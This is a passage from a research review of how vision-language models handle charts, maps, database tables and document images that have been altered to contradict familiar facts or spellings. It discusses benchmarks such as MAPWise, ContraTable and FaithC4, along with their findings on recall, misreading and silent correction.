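A wrong answer can match the original chart's answer by coincidence. ChartMuseum's questions have at least four possible answers. If there are exactly four, a model that picks a wrong answer at random will repeat the original one a third of the time. Stale predictions, which match the original answer, make up about 22% of the proprietary models' errors on the ChartMuseum variants, so coincidence might account for many of them. Coincidence is less likely when the answer is a number, because there are many more possible wrong answers.

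Models also fail to update their answers about charts they can't have memorised. In *LegendBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) generated new charts and edited their legends. When an edit changed only the legend's appearance or position, GPT-4.1 mini gave the same correct answer as before 61% of the time. When an edit changed which series a colour or marker stood for, the model switched to the new correct answer only 31% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did better, at 77% and 80% respectively.

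*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) used bar charts with meaningless names such as "Bebe" and "Zif", so that models could not rely on known facts or familiar charts. Two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters read about 97% of the original values correctly. When one bar's height changed, they read the value correctly both before and after the change about 95% of the time. When the numbers on the axis doubled or halved but the bars looked the same, this fell to 72% and 85%. A model can therefore miss a change because most of the picture is the same.

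Firmer evidence requires knowing what a model was trained on. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, deliberately trained open models on the questions and answers of two benchmarks that use photographs and other images. They then altered the images to change the correct answers, for instance by changing the speed limit on a road sign. Before this training, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 62% on the original images from one benchmark and 78% on the altered ones, which were easier to read. After three passes through the test questions, it scored 99% on the originals and 56% on the altered images.

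This is good evidence of memorisation, because Park and colleagues controlled the training and the untrained model's results show that the altered images weren't harder. Chartographer's developers, by contrast, didn't train the models, and they checked the difficulty of only the reconstructions, so the variants could be harder than the originals.

### Why most failures point to reading and reasoning

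When proprietary models fail on CharXiv and ChartMuseum, they usually give a new but wrong answer (a "noisy update") rather than repeat the old one (a "stale prediction"). Noisy updates outnumber stale predictions by more than three to one, so simple repetition of memorised answers does not explain most of the failures.

In one ChartMuseum question, models must identify when an index of metal prices peaked. The original chart peaks in May 2024, which is printed on the axis. One variant peaks in December 2024, which falls between the printed labels for November and February. GPT-5.4 answered correctly, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose November. Both found roughly the right part of the line but picked a nearby label. This variant is harder than the original because the model has to infer a month that isn't printed.

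Another question, from CharXiv, asks which of several curves has its marker furthest from an axis. The new data did not change the correct answer, so a memorised answer would still have been right. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all answered correctly on the original chart but chose the same wrong curve on the redrawn one. They were evidently responding to the new chart but misreading it.

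Even so, noisy updates don't rule out memorisation of the original. A model might get the original right only because it remembers the answer, then fail to recognise the variant as the same chart and misread it, giving a new wrong answer. The similar scores on originals and reconstructions are evidence against this only if redrawing a chart makes it harder to recognise, but the reconstructions were designed to look like the originals.

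### Changing the question instead of the chart

In *Chart-HQA*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) leave the chart unchanged and add a hypothetical statement to the question. A question about the mountain chart might be "Suppose K2 were 300 metres taller. Which mountain would be the tallest?" They used GPT-4 to help write 2,173 such questions about charts from ChartQA, and human experts checked the questions. GPT-4o scored 85.7% on ChartQA and 62.5% on the hypothetical questions.

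Chen and colleagues wanted to stop models from relying on memory, but hypothetical questions only partly prevent this. A model can't repeat the original answer if the hypothetical changes it, but one that has memorised the heights of K2 and Everest can add 300 metres and answer correctly without looking at the chart. A model can also read the chart perfectly and get the arithmetic wrong. With a Chartographer variant, memorised values are usually wrong for the new chart, and the model doesn't have to apply a hypothetical change.

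## Altered maps and tables

The chart edits so far mostly changed numbers. Maps offer more to change because they also show the names and positions of places. Linked tables also offer more to change, since one altered fact can affect the answers to many questions.

### Three ways to alter a map

Mukhopadhyay, Rajgaria and colleagues (2024), in *MAPWise*, collected 3,000 questions about maps of the United States, India and China. These are choropleth maps, which shade each region according to a value such as the suicide rate. To limit how much models could rely on memory, they took 240 questions about 90 of the US maps and altered the maps in three ways:

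- **Imaginary names:** GPT-4 invented a name for every state. Alabama became Aquilis, for example.
- **Shuffled names:** The states exchanged their real names, so that Alabama became Montana.
- **Jumbled values:** The names stayed in place, but the states exchanged their values.

The map in HallusionBench with Delaware and Arizona swapped is a small version of the shuffled names.

In an invented example, a map shows the share of adults without health insurance, and the question is which state on the Mexican border has the highest share. The original answer is Texas.

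| Version | Right answer | What the answer "Texas" could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Texas | The model read the map or recalled the fact |
| Imaginary names | "Torvane", the new name for Texas | It found the right state but gave the real name |
| Shuffled names | "Ohio", the label now on Texas | It found the right state but gave the real name |
| Jumbled values | Arizona, which now has the darkest shade | It recalled the statistic or misread the shades |

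Renaming the states tests a model's knowledge of places. The shading stays the same, so a model can read it perfectly and still answer "Texas" from memory. Shuffling the values tests its knowledge of statistics, but only if it already knows the original values. A model may well know that many Texans lack insurance, but it is much less likely to remember how many doses of COVID-19 vaccine each state received in a given week, another subject in the US data.

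Imaginary names also add a task that has little to do with reading maps. The map shows only the first two letters of each new name, so the prompt includes a dictionary and tells the model to use it. To answer "Torvane", the model has to find the right state, look up its entry and answer with the new name. A wrong answer can therefore come from failing to follow instructions as well as from misreading or recall.

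### How models from 2024 did on the altered maps

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested six models, all now obsolete. The table shows results for three of them, prompted to reason step by step. For questions whose answer is one state or a list of states, the score is the share of the correct states that the model named.

| Model and version | Yes/no | One state | Count | Range of values | List of states |
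|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, original | 59.2% | 35.4% | 20.0% | 35.4% | 60.2% |
| Imaginary names | 53.1% | 24.0% | 11.1% | 35.4% | 38.3% |
| Shuffled names | 63.3% | 25.0% | 22.2% | 37.5% | 25.7% |
| Jumbled values | 53.1% | 30.2% | 31.1% | 40.6% | 45.4% |
| Idefics, original | 55.1% | 31.3% | 13.3% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Imaginary names | 46.9% | 0% | 8.9% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Shuffled names | 53.1% | 12.5% | 13.3% | 25.0% | 14.0% |
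| Jumbled values | 32.7% | 14.6% | 11.1% | 24.0% | 43.9% |
| InternLM, original | 46.9% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 14.6% | 40.8% |
| Imaginary names | 53.1% | 0% | 20.0% | 8.3% | 9.9% |
| Shuffled names | 55.1% | 10.4% | 15.6% | 13.5% | 15.3% |
| Jumbled values | 42.9% | 13.5% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 30.8% |

Renaming mainly hurt answers that consist of state names. Idefics and InternLM never gave the right imaginary name when a question asked for one state. Scores on the other types of question mostly changed less. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that the models could usually follow the instructions but went wrong when they had to produce the new names. Another, simpler reason is that renaming the states does not change the lowest value on the west coast or the number of states that have it. A model can ignore the new names and still answer such questions correctly.

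A more detailed prompt told the models to identify the relevant regions and places, read their values from the legend and then reason about them. The results give some idea of how much the dictionary itself lowered scores. With this prompt, Gemini scored 43.8% on naming one state with imaginary names, slightly higher than on the original maps (39.6%), so it could evidently use the dictionary. With shuffled names it scored only 25.0%, and its score on lists fell from 63.3% on the original maps to 9.5%.

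Both renamed versions had the same shades and outlines, so misplaced real names seem to have caused more trouble than invented ones. Interference from known geography would explain this. But if the shuffled maps also came with a dictionary, Gemini may have misapplied it, since a list that changes Alabama to Montana and Montana to something else is confusing.

Jumbled values had no consistent effect. Gemini's score on counting rose by 11 points with the step-by-step prompt and fell by 13 with the more detailed one. With only about 48 questions of each type, differences of this size can easily arise by chance. Gemini's score on lists fell with both prompts, by 15 and 22 points, which is better evidence of a real effect.

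Jumbling may also make a map harder to read, whatever the model remembers. Neighbouring states often have similar values, and jumbling breaks up these patterns. In *Do Maps Still Matter for Machines*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on artificial maps and also gave them the underlying data. The models' median accuracy was 65.6% when high or low values formed clusters and 54.0% when the values were random.

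MAPWise can't show how often the models replaced what they had read with what they remembered. It didn't ask them the questions without the maps, so it isn't clear which statistics they already knew, and the published scores don't show how many wrong answers matched the original map. The models also read ordinary maps badly. With the step-by-step prompt, Gemini got 59.2% of the original yes/no questions right, not much better than guessing, while people got 94.7% right on a separate sample of US questions.

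The scores for GPT-4o are hard to trust. With the step-by-step prompt, 23 of its 24 published results are between 1.5 and 2.2 points above Gemini's, even though Gemini's scores change by more than 20 points between some versions. Two different models are unlikely to differ by such a steady margin, so the published figures may contain an error.

### Newer map tests mostly avoid conflict

Recent map benchmarks mostly try to prevent recall instead of contradicting what a model knows. Wei and colleagues used small districts from several countries, replaced their names with random two-letter codes and generated the patterns of values by computer. *Toward AI-Friendly Cartography* (2026) reports that two models averaged 27.95% on questions of this kind without seeing the map, almost exactly what guessing would give (27.8%).

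Models still misread such maps often. Wei and colleagues tested them in early 2026, asking for direct answers:

| Reader, with only the map | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Four geography students, on a sample | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.5% |
| Guessing | 27.6% |

An altered version of these maps would therefore need a control for misreading.

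Wei and colleagues also made a version with real US districts and realistic names. With only the map, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 71.9% for Kimi K2.5 and from 46.9% to 52.7% for the open model InternVL3.5-8B. Wei and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that Kimi drew on its knowledge of US geography, since some questions are about whether one district borders another or lies to its north. But the US outlines may also have been easier to read than the original mixture of countries. Shuffling the real names, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did, would be a useful next step, because a model that relies on knowing the places should then become less accurate.

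In *MapIQ*, Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2025) contradicted a convention instead of a fact. Darker shades usually mean higher values, but on some of their maps lighter shades did. Of 15 design changes, this one lowered accuracy the most for both models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL. A model that applies the usual convention without checking the legend would get many comparisons backwards, even if it knows nothing about the statistics mapped. The experiment used only 36 base maps, and Srivastava and colleagues did not test misleading maps.

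Other recent benchmarks use real maps, as *MapVerse* (2026) does, or rely on questions designed to require reasoning from the map, as *MapQA* does with more than 4,200 questions. Neither approach shows how a model responds when the map contradicts what it learned in training.

### ContraTable: a football database with altered facts

In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) altered a copy of a public database of football players, clubs, matches and transfers. Their benchmark, ContraTable, has 214 questions, each with one version for the original database and one for the altered copy. The examples below are invented.

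| Type of question | Number | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-table lookup | 61 | Read one row of one table | What is the capital of Spain? |
| Linked lookup | 79 | Follow links between tables | What is the capital of the country where Bayern Munich play? |
| Temporal reasoning | 74 | Work out which rows matter, for instance by date, then compare or follow links | In which country did this player's club play on 1 March 2024? |

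The alterations cover facts about countries (capitals, continents and football confederations), clubs (countries, competitions and stadiums) and players (such as citizenship, height and preferred foot). For names and categories, Wang and Liu replaced every value with another one from the same list, using each replacement once. The capitals might change like this:

| Country | Original capital | Altered capital |
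|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Madrid |
| Spain | Madrid | Rome |
| Italy | Rome | Berlin |
| Germany | Berlin | Paris |

Wang and Liu replace each value v with σ(v), where σ is a permutation of the list and σ(v) ≠ v for every v. Each capital still belongs to exactly one country, so the question "Which country's capital is Rome?" still has one answer. If they had only changed France's capital to Madrid, France and Spain would have shared a capital.

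They changed related fields together, such as a country's name and its code, and altered heights and dates only slightly. They left identification numbers, transfers and match events unchanged, so the links between tables still work. These rules still allow absurd combinations, such as Spain lying in Asia and having Rome as its capital. In the prompt, they told the model to use only the tables but did not mention that some of the facts were false.

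### Do the gaps grow with the number of reasoning steps?

The table shows how many percentage points each model lost on the altered database, with its accuracy on the original in brackets. A negative number means the model did better on the altered database.

| Model | Single-table lookup | Linked lookup | Temporal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −1.6 (98.4%) | 6.3 (94.9%) | 5.4 (94.6%) |
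| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 (100%) | 10.1 (94.9%) | 18.9 (77.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.6 (98.4%) | 20.3 (89.9%) | 10.8 (66.2%) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | −1.6 (96.7%) | 20.3 (92.4%) | 14.9 (59.5%) |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 4.9 (91.8%) | 31.6 (74.7%) | 12.2 (45.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 19.7 (88.5%) | 43.0 (78.5%) | 9.5 (40.5%) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 14.8 (80.3%) | 29.1 (63.3%) | 8.1 (43.2%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 16.4 (73.8%) | 13.9 (30.4%) | 1.4 (29.7%) |
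| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 11.5 (45.9%) | 2.5 (10.1%) | 5.4 (28.4%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 16.4 (18.0%) | −1.3 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

Wang and Liu conclude that the gap grows from direct, single-table lookups to linked tables and temporal reasoning. Their results support this for linked tables, where seven of the ten models had a larger gap than on single-table lookups, several by a very large margin. But only GPT-5.4 Mini had its largest gap on temporal questions. Six models had their largest gap on linked lookups, and the three weakest had theirs on single-table lookups.

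Wang and Liu point out that a model with low accuracy on the original database has less accuracy to lose. This only partly explains the smaller drop on temporal questions, because Qwen3.5-9B's relative loss was smaller too, at about a sixth of its correct answers compared with more than a fifth on linked lookups. Temporal questions also use transfers and matches, which are the same in both databases, so a question about how many transfers a player made might have the same answer in both.

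Linked lookups give a model more chances to go wrong, which could by itself explain the larger gap on them, but this doesn't fit Qwen3.5-9B's results very well. A model that recalls the familiar fact in 5% of lookups would get 5% of one-step questions wrong, but 14% of three-step questions (1 − 0.95³). If each linked question needed two altered facts, Qwen3.5-9B would have to recall the familiar fact in about 12% of lookups to lose as many answers as it did. At that rate, it would have made about seven errors on the 61 altered single-table questions, but it made two.

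Following links may therefore make recall more likely at each step. Alternatively, the linked questions may have used more familiar facts. A model may have learned which country a famous club plays in but not a player's height, and a fact it hasn't learned can't interfere with its reading.

Recall is also harder to recognise when a question has several steps. Suppose that the capitals have changed as above and that the altered database puts Bayern Munich in Spain. The question is the capital of the country where the club plays:

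| How the model answers | Country | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Reads both facts | Spain | Rome |
| Recalls the country and reads the capital | Germany | Paris |
| Reads the country and recalls the capital | Spain | Madrid |
| Recalls both facts | Germany | Berlin |

Three of these answers involve recall, but only "Berlin" is true in the real world, so counting only "Berlin" as recall would miss the other two. Two changes can also cancel each other out. If the database put Bayern Munich in Italy, the displayed answer would be Berlin, and a model could get it right entirely from memory.

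### What ContraTable leaves unmeasured

Wang and Liu did not check whether the models knew each original fact. They chose football because models are likely to know many facts about it, and they plan to ask the questions without the tables in future work. Lee and colleagues included such a test in CVLAT, which is one reason their results are more informative about recall.

Wang and Liu also leave for later how many wrong answers matched the original database. But they read the models' explanations for answers that changed, and found that many explanations used real-world knowledge instead of the altered values. This is good evidence that recall caused some of the errors, but it doesn't show how many.

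As with reVLAT, the lower scores can include errors that aren't overrides. For instance, a model may fail to follow a link between two tables and answer from memory instead. A third database with neutral names would help identify these cases.

The two versions of a question also don't always match exactly. A program filled in the names separately for each database, so a pair may ask about different players or clubs. This adds some noise to the gaps but probably doesn't explain the largest ones.

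*Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixed sources. Each question depends on a fictional chain of facts that runs through a table, a passage and a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts). Some questions start from the table and others from the graph, which lets researchers test whether the order matters.

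### Altered tables as images

ContraTable supplies its tables as comma-separated text, so the models' errors can't come from misreading an image. The errors show that a conflict with known facts can cause mistakes even without an image, but not how much worse the models perform when the table is an image.

HallusionBench does show altered tables as images, in 69 of its questions. But these are yes/no questions, and there is no text version for comparison. A better experiment would give the same model both the original and the altered table, each as text and as an image. The extra loss from using an image would be

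(original − altered, as images) − (original − altered, as text).

For example, a model might score 95% on the original tables and 85% on the altered ones when they are given as text, but 90% and 65% when they are given as images. The gap would be 10 points for text and 25 for images, so images would widen it by 15 points. Researchers would still need a version with neutral names to tell whether the model misread the altered tables or read them correctly but answered from memory.

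*TABVERSE* (2026) already covers half of this experiment by giving models the same unaltered tables as text and as images. Applying Wang and Liu's swaps to those tables would complete it.

On ordinary tables, models don't always lose much accuracy when they read images instead of text. *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* (2025) reports that models scored higher with images on two datasets, while on the others the scores were similar or text led by about 1–10%. The loss depends heavily on the model. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), showing text as an image lowered accuracy by 31.0 points for one open model (NEO-9B-SFT) but by only 0.3 for another (MiMo-VL-7B-RL).

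Vision-language models still make many errors on table images. In *TableVista* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored around 72% on tables in four visual styles, and 68.8% when the table was split into separate blocks. In *MERIT*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) identify extracting evidence from the image as a bottleneck, and train the image encoder specifically on tables to improve it.

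## Altered text in documents

Altered text in a document can contradict a known fact or an expected spelling. Marie Curie was born in 1867, so a page that gives the year as 1876 contradicts a fact, although every word on it is ordinary. A page that calls her a "phyiscist" departs only from the spelling that readers of English expect. A model might answer "1867" when asked which year the first page gives, or write "physicist" when asked to copy the second page exactly. The second error is silent correction, which means transcribing altered text as the expected text without saying so.

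A model that does well on pages with false facts may still do poorly on pages with misspellings, and vice versa. A false year looks as normal as a true one, so only a model that has learned the fact is likely to replace it. A misspelling is improbable for any model trained on English, whatever it has learned about Curie. The tasks usually differ too. When a model answers a question, it can draw on either the page or a remembered fact. When it copies a page, it produces the text piece by piece and can slip into a familiar spelling at any word. A model could therefore copy the false birth year "1876" correctly and still answer "1867" when asked when Curie was born.

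### The same passage as text and as an image

ContraTable supplied its altered tables only as text. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, compared text with images, using passages of prose, whereas most earlier studies of conflicts between images and memory used photographs. They tested 13 models as follows:

1. They asked a multiple-choice question five times without a passage, and kept it only if the model gave the same answer every time.
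2. They chose a passage that supported a different answer.
3. They gave the model the question with the passage, either as text or as a picture of the same text in black on white.
4. They asked for an answer in the model's own words three times. The model counted as following the passage only if all three replies matched the passage's answer.

If the model's own answer was wrong, the researchers used a true passage instead of a false one. The test therefore measures how readily a model gives up its own answer, whether that answer or the passage is right.

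The questions come from two datasets, NQ-Swap and ConflictQA. NQ-Swap uses Longpre and colleagues' method of replacing only the answer in a real passage. For ConflictQA, a language model wrote a whole new passage supporting a different answer. The table shows how often some of the models followed the passage. These rates are calculated from the published differences between the two formats.

| Model | ConflictQA, text | ConflictQA, image | NQ-Swap, text | NQ-Swap, image |
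|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% | 53% | 34% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 41% | 32% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82% | 89% | 68% | 73% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 93% | 77% | 57% | 28% |

Showing a passage as an image instead of text can change whether a model follows the passage or its own knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed ConflictQA passages about a fifth of the time when they were given as text and more than half the time when they were given as images. On each dataset, nine of the 13 models followed images more often than text, though many of the differences were small. On ConflictQA, the gap between the two formats was less than five percentage points for seven models.

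Misreading can't explain why a model follows an image more often, since a passage is harder to follow if the model misreads it. It may well explain why the LLaVA models followed images less. Lee, Yoon and Kim measured each model's preference with a normalised gap,

gap = 100 × (F_image − F_text) / (F_image + F_text),

where F is the rate of following the passage in each format. They then made Qwen2.5-VL process images the way LLaVA does, in views of 336 by 336 pixels. Its gap on NQ-Swap moved from +9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA's own −34.92. The smaller views probably made the text harder to read.

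The low rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 don't show how often these models gave the recalled answer, because they may also have given a third answer, or different answers on different attempts. The scoring also counts any reply that contains the passage's answer as following the passage, even if the reply mentions that answer only to reject it.

The preference for images can also depend on the order of the sources. In another test, models received a text and an image that supported different answers, both contradicting the model's own. On ConflictQA, reversing the order changed which format eight of the 13 models favoured. InternVL3-8B, for instance, had a gap of −93 when the text came second and +59 when the image came second, so it mostly followed whichever source came last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the image in both orders.

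### FaithC4: scrambled and misspelt words

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested linguistic expectations with FaithC4, a set of 1,455 single-page documents (500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean). They took text from the web, altered some of the words and then turned the result into page images, so they knew exactly what each page showed. They used three kinds of alteration:

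- **Scrambling** reorders the letters inside a word, so that "standard" becomes "sdanartd".
- **Random substitution** replaces every letter, giving something like "xkpmewqi".
- **Visual substitution** uses letters of similar shape, as in "stsndord".

Each alteration changed about 5% of the characters on a page. In English, that meant scrambling 7.3% of the words. The researchers did not scramble the Chinese text because Chinese has no spaces between words.

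The researchers tested 15 systems for optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text. Thirteen were vision-language models, eight of them general and five specialised for OCR. The other two, Tesseract and docTR, are traditional programs that recognise characters with little or no help from a language model. The researchers prompted the general models to extract all the text and didn't mention misspellings.

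The table shows some of the results for scrambled English pages. The fourth column multiplies the two before it, so its figures are approximate.

| System | Scrambled words transcribed wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original word | Restored, out of all scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| docTR | 0.80% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
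| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.35% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.33% | 1.2% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 1.96% | 53.69% | 1.1% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% |

The percentages in the third column are shares of each system's errors, since its error types add up to 100%. The paper's text instead describes them as shares of all scrambled words, which would mean that olmOCR-2-7B silently corrected more than half of those words. In fact, olmOCR-2-7B transcribed about 95% of the scrambled words exactly and silently corrected roughly one in 35. Qwen3.5-4B silently corrected about one in 120.

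Silent correction was therefore uncommon, even in the models most prone to it. It's still good evidence that language expectations affected the output, because a model that only confused a few letters would rarely produce the exact original word. Gemini 3 Flash never silently corrected the scrambled words, so a vision-language model need not have this problem.

Visual substitution is weaker evidence of recall because some replacements, such as "rn" for "m", are almost impossible to tell from the original in small print. A model that restores the original word may only have misread the altered one.

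The results differed between languages. The alterations raised GPT-5.4 mini's error rate by an average of 1.5 percentage points in English and 4.2 in Korean. Qwen3-VL-4B made slightly fewer errors on altered Chinese pages than on clean ones. The published breakdown of restored words covers only English.

The prompt's open wording was part of the problem. In a separate comparison, Lee, Ak and colleagues warned two models that a page might contain typos and told them not to correct anything. With this prompt, scrambling raised Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate by 1.07 points instead of 2.04, but its error rate on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.

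### Errors on words that nobody altered

Scrambling some words also made the models worse at transcribing the unaltered words. Qwen3.5-4B got 0.35% of words wrong on clean pages, but 2.18% of the unaltered words wrong on scrambled pages. For olmOCR-2-7B, the error rate rose from 0.42% to 3.76%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate barely changed, from 0.35% to 0.41%, and Tesseract's rose from 0.40% to 0.57%.

Errors on the unscrambled words greatly outnumber the silent corrections. An English page in FaithC4 has about 600 words, of which about 44 are scrambled. At the published rates, Qwen3.5-4B would make one or two errors on the scrambled words and about 12 on the rest. On a clean page it would make about two errors.

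Lee, Ak and colleagues suggest that these errors and the silent corrections have a common cause. Skipped or garbled lines are another possible cause, since they would affect altered and unaltered words alike, and Qwen3.5-4B's error rates for the two are fairly close (3.00% and 2.18%). The published rates combine omitted words with wrong ones, so they don't show which explanation is correct.

### What happens inside Qwen3-VL-4B

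To study silent correction inside a model, the researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to reply with only that word. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of the scrambled cases and 6.0% of the visual substitutions. It never did so with random letters, which don't resemble any particular word.

They then compared the model's internal activity for the original and altered versions of each page. Qwen3-VL-4B has 36 layers, which process the input one after another. At every fourth layer and at the last one, they recorded the output for each version as a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The similarity was above 0.999 up to layer 12. By the final layer it had fallen to 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for visual substitutions and 0.32 for random letters.

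Silent corrections occurred almost entirely where the similarity stayed high. When the researchers divided the scrambled words into four equal groups by final similarity, 19 of the 20 restored words were in the most similar group, making up nearly a fifth of it. The two least similar groups had none.

Lee, Ak and colleagues conclude that a model restores an altered word when the alteration hardly changes the word's internal representation. But the similarity could also be a result of the restoration. The final layer's output determines the first token of the answer, so if the model is about to write "problem" for both "problem" and "prbolem", the two outputs will be similar for that reason alone. Similarity in the early layers can't explain why the model restores some words and not others, because it was high for every word.

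They also found that the model gave more attention to the part of the image containing the altered word, about twice as much at layers 4 and 32 when the word was scrambled. Attention is the weight the model gives to each part of its input. They take this to mean that the model detects the alteration but doesn't act on it. However, these are averages over all the scrambled words, 69% of which the model copied exactly, so they don't show that it detected the alteration in the 20 words it restored. In the group that contained 19 of those 20, attention to the word was slightly lower than in the other groups.

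The model restored short scrambled words more often than long ones. It restored between 7.6% and 10.0% of those with four to six letters, 3.2% of those with seven, and none of the 138 longer ones. The researchers describe a sharp cutoff after seven letters, but only two of the restored words had seven letters, so its exact position is uncertain.

The model sometimes replied with an unrelated word from the same page, such as "innovation" for "Leonardo" in an article about innovation. The researchers attribute this to the scrambling of the highlighted word, but the model gave unrelated answers 3.9% of the time when the word was scrambled and 2.8% of the time when it was unaltered. Most of these errors probably happened because the model failed to find the highlighted word.

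### "Squeaker" and other improbable words

Language expectations should matter more when the image gives the model less information. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* using DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses a page into a small number of visual tokens, the units in which its language model receives the image. Its modes include Tiny, Small and Base, in order of decreasing compression.

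One test replaced important words in 112 English pages with absurd ones. For example, "published in other issues of the Speaker" became "breadboxed in other whispers of the Squeaker", and DeepSeek-OCR transcribed "Squeaker" as "Square". Other tests swapped or shuffled letters within words, or replaced the whole text with random strings.

| Precision of DeepSeek-OCR | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
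| Normal text | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd words | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random strings only | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

Absurd words lowered the model's score by 11 points in Tiny mode but by less than one point in Base mode. With enough visual detail, the model could nearly always transcribe a word that made no sense in the sentence.

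The "Squeaker" example is weaker evidence than these averages. DeepSeek-OCR also misread the original sentence, writing "Special Issue" in place of the words about the Speaker's issues, so it had trouble with this part of the page even without the alteration. "Square" isn't the original word either. The clearest example of silent correction is "ayreadl", which the model transcribed as "already".

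Liang and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-OCR with other systems on normal text and random strings. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 98.7% to 56.8%, while PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%. The strings were evidently legible, so the larger losses show that the vision-language models depend heavily on familiar words. The paper attributes most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in its compressed modes to "linguistic hallucination", which is too strong because a model can use context to read an unclear letter correctly. Random strings have no familiar version for a model to restore, so this test measures how much accuracy drops without helpful context, not whether models silently correct altered text.

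### Ancient Greek and Arabic editions

Scholars who digitise old books often need the exact wording, including unusual forms. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language models and two traditional OCR systems on Ancient Greek and Arabic. It used scans of real editions, as well as clean page images made with either the order of the words or the letters within them changed. The table shows how many percentage points the strongest alterations added to the character error rate. Each range covers the systems' median changes.

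| Systems | Word order changed | Letters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language models, Greek | +0.17 to +0.62 | +12.61 to +42.45 |
| Traditional OCR, Greek | −0.01 to +0.05 | +2.79 to +6.05 |
| Vision-language models, Arabic | 0.00 to +1.65 | +10.55 to +26.24 |
| Traditional OCR, Arabic | −0.38 to 0.00 | +2.53 to +5.65 |

Nonsensical word order did little harm, and absurd words did similarly little harm to DeepSeek-OCR in Base mode. On clear pages, the models seem to rely more on each word's spelling than on the sentence's meaning.

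The strongest letter alteration scrambled all the letters in a sentence, which left few recognisable words to restore. Karamolegkou and colleagues caution that the models may have been repairing the text or may have been more sensitive to unfamiliar sequences of letters.

To investigate further, they calculated an "image gain" for each token t, meaning each small piece of text that a model produced when transcribing the real scans:

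gain(t) = log p(t | image, prompt) − log p(t | prompt).

If the gain is close to zero, the model would have been about as likely to produce that token without the image. On the Greek scans, olmOCR-2-7B had lower gains when it substituted a different word than when it got only an accent or similar mark wrong, which suggests it was partly guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, so its wrong words depended more on the image. A plausible wrong word therefore isn't enough to prove that a model ignored the page.

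Average accuracy is also a poor guide to this problem on the real scans. LightOnOCR-1B and Kraken, a traditional system trained on similar editions, both had a median character error rate of 4.1% in Greek, but Kraken transcribed 53.4% of lines perfectly and LightOnOCR-1B only 27.3%. When the vision-language models got a Greek word wrong, they produced a different real Greek word 27.2% of the time, compared with 17.1% for Kraken. In Arabic, the figures were 44.5% and 21.9%. A proofreader or spellchecker is more likely to miss an error that is a real word.

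### Amounts, names and dates

Correcting "paymnet" to "payment" in a contract rarely does harm, but changing an amount, a name or a date can alter who owes what to whom, and the rest of the document may not reveal the error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the example of "1,250.00" becoming "12,500.00", which a character error rate would count the same as an error in ordinary prose. The same kind of error in a medical record could multiply a dose by ten.

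*FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured transcription errors by 13 systems on 859 pages from financial documents, in which experts had marked 9,481 facts. Transcribing "(1,200)" as "1,200", for instance, counts as an error because accountants use brackets to mark negative numbers. The systems preserved between 65.68% and 97.23% of the facts and were least reliable on numbers and currency units. Similarity to the correct text was a poor guide to how many facts a system preserved. Two systems differed by only 0.12 points in the share of words they matched, but by 7.22 points in the share of facts they preserved.

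*Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 comparison of systems that extract data from templated documents, found that all five commercial systems did worst on the date field.

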